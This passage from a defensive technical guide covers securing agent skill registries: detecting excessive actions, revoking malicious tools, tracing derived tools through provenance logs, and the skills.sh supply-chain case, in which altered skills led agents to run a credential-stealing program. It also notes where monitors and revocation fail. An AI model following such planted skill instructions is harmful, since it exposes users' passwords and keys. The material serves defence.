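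SkillScope finds such actions and rewrites the skill before anyone publishes or uses it. It builds a graph of the steps in the instructions and scripts, and a language model picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's purpose. For each suspicious step, SkillScope generates requests that would lead to it and runs the skill on each request with and without the step. It counts the step as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the agent completes the task without it. It then adds a condition to the skill so that the agent takes the step only when the user's request calls for it.

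In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 that had excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It also flagged excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate from a manual check of a sample that about 94% of these findings are correct.

Agents completed all 249 legitimate tasks when SkillScope put conditions on the excessive actions, but only 144 when those actions were deleted altogether. Deletion did worse because an action that one request didn't need was essential for another. The tasks appear to be the ones SkillScope had generated while writing the conditions, so the conditions might fit requests from real users less well.

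The conditions didn't always prevent excessive actions. Before the rewriting, the researchers counted 472 cases of an excessive action in a particular task. Afterwards, 54 remained, about one in nine. Results were similar in four commercial coding agents, where 27 to 38 of 279 excessive actions still occurred. In some cases the agent overlooked the new condition among the skill's other instructions. This weakness is inherent in the method, because the condition is a sentence that the model has to read and obey. The method is useful against careless design, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to protect a password.

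SkillScope's definition of an unnecessary action can also cover useful precautions. A tool that backs up a file before overwriting it completes its task just as well without the backup, so SkillScope could treat the backup as excessive and skip it unless the user asks for one. An operator should check the rewritten skills for lost precautions.

### Tools written while the system is running

Limits that people set in advance can fail when agents add tools to a registry every day. It therefore matters where a system applies its limits and how it handles each new tool.

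| System | Where the limits apply | What a newly written tool requires |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's certificates | When an agent requests access | A new certificate for every agent that has the tool |
| ETDI | In the client, when it receives the definition | A signature and one approval |
| ClosureBound | Just before an action becomes final | An authorisation that covers the tool and its dependencies |
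| SkillScope | In the skill's text and scripts | A new analysis and a rewritten skill |
| Agent libOS | At each operation that a tool requests | Nothing beyond the calling agent's permissions |

Of these, only Agent libOS was designed for agents that write and register tools as they work. Because Zhang's system checks the operations themselves, the operator doesn't have to predict what a new tool will do. The system made no wrong decisions in Zhang's own small test. Zhou's certificates also deal with new tools explicitly, but they stop work until somebody has authorised the tools.

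SkillGuard also applies limits during use. According to Zhu and Wang, it connects the list of permissions a skill declares with the user's authorisation and monitors the skill while it runs. They say it covers only part of what a skill depends on. For a tool that an agent has just written, somebody would first have to produce a reliable list of its permissions.

Checking operations only against the caller's permissions has the same weakness as invoker's rights, because if agent B runs a graph-drawing tool written by agent A, the tool could email data using B's permission. Also checking operations against the tool's declared needs would block the email, unless A had declared email as a need. In that case, the operator also needs to check against A's permissions, or have a reviewer ask why a graph-drawing tool has to send email.

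SkillScope's analysis takes more work than a permission check, but an operator can run it automatically on new tools. It used an average of about 47,000 tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per skill. That is reasonable for a tool in regular use, but too much for every tool a busy team's agents write. The analysis also can't detect a later change to an outside page, because it runs the skill before the change happens.

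A tool that only reads measurements probably needs just a fixed hash and the intersection rule, and its new versions can wait for a nightly review. For a tool that sets voltages or spends money, the server should also check the dependencies and the actual values at every call, even if a library update sometimes stops an experiment until a person has looked at it.

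## Withdrawing a stored tool and everything made from it

Some harmful tools will pass every check, and the operator will have to withdraw them after agents have begun to use them. Deleting a tool's registry entry stops agents from finding it there, but the same code may keep running elsewhere with the same access. Revocation stops agents from using the tool at all, including through copies and tools made from it.

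### What survives deletion

Six things can remain after somebody deletes a tool that agents have used for a month:

| What remains | Why deletion doesn't reach it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in running sessions | The model's context already contains them | A server that refuses the call or, for a skill's text, a new session |
| Installed copies | Each is a separate file on another machine | Deleting every copy, or cutting off the access they all use |
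| Tools derived from it | They have their own names and entries | Tracing and suspending each one |
| Credentials it held | A service accepts a password from anyone who has it | Cancelling them at the service that issued them |
| Scheduled jobs it started | The computer's scheduler runs them without the registry | Cancelling the jobs and stopping any that are running |
| Records it came from | An agent can read them and write the tool again | Moving them where no agent can read them |

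Written skills are the hardest to remove from a running session. *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that a skill's text joins the agent's instructions and stays in context after the skill has finished. A server can't block the skill by refusing a call, because the agent follows the text using its own tools.

Copies may also be in the same registry under other names, so removing one listing leaves the others. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills in an old copy of the ClawHub marketplace. It counts each combination of author and skill name separately because attackers republished the same skill under new names or accounts.

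The source records matter most in systems that write skills automatically. A program that condenses each day's sessions into skills overnight may recreate a deleted skill from the same sessions. Ying and colleagues tested only the reverse. They deleted the records, and the skills kept working. An operator therefore has to deal with both the skills and the records.

Backups can also bring back a withdrawn tool. In Agent libOS, the system in which agents register tools without gaining new rights, a checkpoint saves information about the tools an agent has written, so an agent started from an old checkpoint could have a tool that the operator has since withdrawn. Zhang designed the system so that such an agent doesn't regain any permission revoked since the checkpoint.

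A registry for agents should permanently retire the name of a withdrawn tool, as package registries now do. Some registries reserve a deleted name for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then release it. According to *skills registry threat models*, an attacker then knows exactly when to claim the name and supply new code to everyone who still asks for it. Reusing a name is also risky because if a user once chose "always allow" for `tidy_logs`, that approval may apply to any future tool with that name.

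### Cutting off access

An operator can't delete a copy on a machine nobody knows about. But a copy can't harm the laboratory's magnet without access to it, so cutting off that access is usually better than trying to find and delete every copy.

The capability literature has a standard way to do this, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe in *Capability Myths Demolished*. Instead of giving a program direct access to a resource, its owner gives it access to an intermediary that passes requests on. The owner keeps a separate switch that makes the intermediary stop. For the gate in the laboratory example, it could look like this:

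```python
from types import SimpleNamespace

def make_revocable(real_gate):
    target = [real_gate]

    def voltage(*args):
        if not target:
            raise PermissionError("access withdrawn")
        return target[0].voltage(*args)

    return SimpleNamespace(voltage=voltage), target.clear

gate_for_tool, revoke = make_revocable(gate)
```

The server gives `gate_for_tool` to `ramp_gate`, which uses it like the real gate. The operator keeps `revoke`, which empties the list when called. Every later request through that intermediary then fails, whichever agent makes it and whether or not the tool is still in the registry. If each tool has its own intermediary, the operator can cut off one tool without stopping the others.

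This works only if the tool has no other route to the gate. InstrMCP binds its tools to the notebook's whole namespace, so a tool there could use the real `gate` directly. Python code can also inspect other functions in the same process and read the objects they hold references to. The intermediary therefore has to run in a separate process or on a separate machine if the tool is hostile.

Revoking access in the middle of an operation can itself be dangerous. If the operator calls `revoke` after step 23 of a ramp from zero to 0.5 volts, the electrode stays at 0.23 volts. Somebody must then bring it to a safe voltage some other way, so a tool that controls equipment needs a shutdown procedure that works without the tool.

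Revocation also requires somebody to notice the problem and act. An expiring grant ends unless somebody renews it. Zhang's system lets a grant have an expiry time, a limited number of uses or both, and checks the grant again immediately before an operation reaches an outside service. If grants last 24 hours, a forgotten copy loses access within a day of the last renewal. Shorter grants leave less time for harm but cause more interruptions when the renewal service fails. If a program renews every grant without checking whether anyone still needs the tool, expiry protects only against copies that the program no longer tracks.

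Passwords and access keys need the same treatment, because a tool may have stored them or sent them somewhere. If 30 tools share one database password, cancelling it stops all 30, so an operator may put that off until the evidence is certain. If each tool has its own credential, the operator can cancel one on suspicion without stopping the others. Zhang goes further by keeping credentials in the host program. A tool can only name a service that the host has registered, so a copy of the tool contains no password to steal or cancel.

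### Going back to an earlier version

Sometimes only the latest version of a tool is bad, and the operator can restore the previous one. PSN, a system in Li's survey, automatically reverses certain changes to its library if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. If each task either passes or fails, one extra failure is enough to trigger a reversal, because it lowers the success rate by about 33 percentage points.

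Such a rule is good at catching a revision that breaks something. It would not catch a tool that does its job and also steals passwords, because the tool's success rate stays the same. Rolling back to a checkpoint also does not undo an email, a payment or any other outside action, as Zhang states explicitly.

### What a change notice guarantees

When an operator removes a tool from an MCP server, the server sends its usual change notice to subscribed clients, which then have to fetch the list again to find out what is missing. A client that did not subscribe may keep using its saved list for as long as the server's last response suggested. If that was an hour, the client may keep offering the withdrawn tool to the model for most of that time. Even a client that fetches the new list may leave the old definition in an ongoing conversation, and the Cursor user's report suggests that at least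 one client ignored change notices until it restarted. Clients don't reply to these notices, so the server can't use them to tell which clients have acted.

The notice is therefore useful for avoiding failed calls, but it doesn't revoke anything. To revoke the tool, the server must refuse every call to it, even if the client still lists it. If the tool's code runs on the user's computer, the operator's server never receives the call, so the only remedy is to cut off the access the tool uses.

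### The skills.sh case

In August 2026, Vercel withdrew a group of malicious skills from skills.sh, its public skill registry. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a legitimate AI tool, under a similar name. The copies were harmless when skills.sh first recorded installs on July 5. On July 11 the attacker changed them so they could lead an agent to run a program that collected passwords and keys.

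Zenity Labs noticed the skills on August 1. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns the code-hosting site GitHub, removed the listings and the source files within 12 hours of being told. By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the group. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The install count can't show this, because one user can install a skill several times, the count adds up installs of skills that refer to one another, and some installs took place before July 11.

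The removal was fast, but it covered only the two companies' own platforms. Zenity Labs warns that copied instructions "may remain in downstream repositories, aggregators, and user machines". TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* goes further, reporting that users are not safe until they remove the skills by hand. Zenity's more cautious wording is more reliable, since nobody has counted the remaining copies. Zenity also advises users to find out which machines had the skills, search their outgoing traffic records for the attacker's addresses, and replace any credentials the program could have read unless they can rule out that it ran.

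People wrote these skills, but a skill that an agent writes and shares leaves the same kind of copies. To reach those copies, a registry needs a way to mark a version as bad so that host programs refuse it, a way to warn the users who have it, and a record of who downloaded it. *Skills registry threat models* recommends checking for all three. A business that runs its own registry can build them more easily than a public marketplace can, because it knows which agents connect.

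### Tracing a family of tools

A download record helps to find copies of a tool, but finding tools derived from it requires a record of how each one was made. Li recommends a provenance log with an entry for every addition, revision, merger, split and removal. Ordinary version control records who changed a file and when, but Li notes that it doesn't record which past session or which check justified admitting the tool to the store, and an investigator needs both.

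Here is the log of a small invented family of tools. It starts with `plot_gate_sweep`, which contains password-stealing code that an agent copied from a stranger's `plot_sweep`. A real log would also include dates, authors and test results.

| Entry | Operation | Result | Made from | Also read or called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add | `plot_gate_sweep` v1 | New | Read `plot_sweep` |
| 2 | Add | `load_run` v1 | New | Read the archive's manual |
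| 3 | Revise | `plot_gate_sweep` v2 | `plot_gate_sweep` v1 | |
| 4 | Add | `plot_heatmap` v1 | New | Read `plot_gate_sweep` v1 |
| 5 | Split | `draw_axes` v1 and `save_figure` v1 | `plot_gate_sweep` v2 | |
| 6 | Remove | `plot_gate_sweep` | | Replaced by its two parts |
| 7 | Merge | `run_report` v1 | `load_run` v1 and `save_figure` v1 | |
| 8 | Add | `weekly_digest` v1 | New | Calls `run_report` v1 |

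Months later, somebody notices that `save_figure` contacts an unknown server. The operator suspends the tool and follows the log backwards to find where the harmful code came from. Entry 5 leads to `plot_gate_sweep` v2, entry 3 to v1, and entry 1 to `plot_sweep`. The registry no longer offers `plot_gate_sweep`, but the operator has kept its old versions where agents can't read them. Version 1 already contains the harmful lines.

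The operator then works forwards through the log from version 1, marking as suspect every tool that was made from a suspect tool or written by an agent that had read one, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. The first pass adds version 2 and `plot_heatmap`, the second adds the two halves of the split, and the third adds `run_report`.

| Tool | Connection | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `save_figure` | Contains the harmful code | Keep suspended |
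| `run_report` | Merged from `save_figure` | Suspend and rebuild without it |
| `draw_axes` | The other half of the split | Suspend until somebody has read it |
| `plot_heatmap` | Its author had read version 1 | Suspend until somebody has compared the code |
| `weekly_digest` | Calls `run_report` | Recheck its code, past runs and scheduled jobs |
| `load_run` | Went into `run_report`, took nothing from it | Leave in use |

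`weekly_digest` may contain no bad code of its own, but it has been running `run_report` every week, so the operator has to find out which passwords were on the server during those runs and replace them. `weekly_digest` will also fail next Monday unless somebody supplies a clean replacement for `run_report`.

If the harmful lines had first appeared in version 2, the operator could have restored version 1, and `plot_heatmap` would have needed no action. If the log had recorded only tool names and not version numbers, the operator would have had to suspect `plot_heatmap` whichever version introduced the harmful lines.

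### When the log has gaps

Suppose an agent reads `save_figure` while fixing an unrelated fault. Later in the same session it writes `export_chart`, which saves pictures in much the same way and sends the same passwords. When the system asks the agent to list its sources, it lists none, so the system logs `export_chart` as new. A search starting from `plot_gate_sweep` will therefore never find it.

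The host program can close part of this gap by recording everything an agent reads instead of asking the agent, but this marks too many tools as suspect. In Wu and colleagues' copying experiment, agents saw five existing tools before they wrote each new one. If every agent did this, each tool would be read, on average, during the writing of five later ones. Tracing three steps from a harmful tool could then lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 suspects, enough to put every tool in a registry of 100 under suspicion. The operator then has to rank them, perhaps by searching first for distinctive lines of the harmful code.

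Searching for lines fails if an agent has rewritten the code or condensed it into a written instruction. The tool's behavior is then the best remaining clue. Searching outgoing traffic for the attacker's address, as Zenity Labs advises, would reveal `export_chart` whether or not the log connects it to anything. But this works only after the tool has run, and only if it contacts the same address.

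Agents must also be unable to edit the log, and the log must keep up with the speed at which they work. Li considers libraries that change 100 to 1,000 times a day and finds no system that combines a full record of every change with checks on how tools are used together. Li suggests testing two approaches, though neither would recover a source that nobody recorded. One undoes changes by working back through the log, and the other uses cryptographic records to tie each skill to the session that justified admitting it.

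### Suspending or deleting

Li uses "prune" to mean either removing a skill or quarantining it. The choice matters when other tools depend on the skill, and Li warns that removal is risky in libraries that store skills as a network of dependencies. If `weekly_digest` depends on `run_report`, deleting `run_report` breaks it at once. Quarantining `run_report` also stops `weekly_digest`, but the operator can restore `run_report` in a minute if a scanner flagged it by mistake, and false alarms are common with most scanners.

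Suspension also preserves the evidence. Without the old versions of `plot_gate_sweep`, nobody could have established when the harmful code was added. But agents must be blocked from reading a suspended tool's code as well as from calling the tool, since an agent that can read the code can copy it.

An operator should suspend no more than the evidence requires. *skills registry threat models* criticises registries that combine withdrawing one version, removing a whole skill and banning its author into a single action, so that one false alarm hides everything the author has published. Suspending every tool written by the agent that wrote `plot_gate_sweep` would be the same mistake. That agent may have written half the registry, and most of those tools have nothing to do with the stranger's code.

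Taking a tool away can also change what agents do next. When Ying and colleagues tested defences on 15 tasks, a monitor that blocked risky actions stopped every attack. When they also removed the skills that a reviewer had flagged, two attacks succeeded, because the system picked other harmful skills whose actions the monitor didn't recognise. Two cases could be chance, but the mechanism is plausible in any library that agents search by description. If the operator suspends `save_figure` but misses `export_chart`, the next agent that needs to save a picture will probably find `export_chart`. The operator should therefore run a few typical requests after every withdrawal and check which tools the agents choose instead.

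Permanent deletion makes sense once the investigation is over and nothing depends on the tool, or sooner if its code contains a password or personal data that nobody should keep. The log entry and the retired name should stay even after deletion. If a tool can move equipment or spend money, the operator should cut off its access on the first credible report and fix the broken dependencies afterwards. A tool that only draws graphs and has no network access can usually stay in use while somebody checks it.
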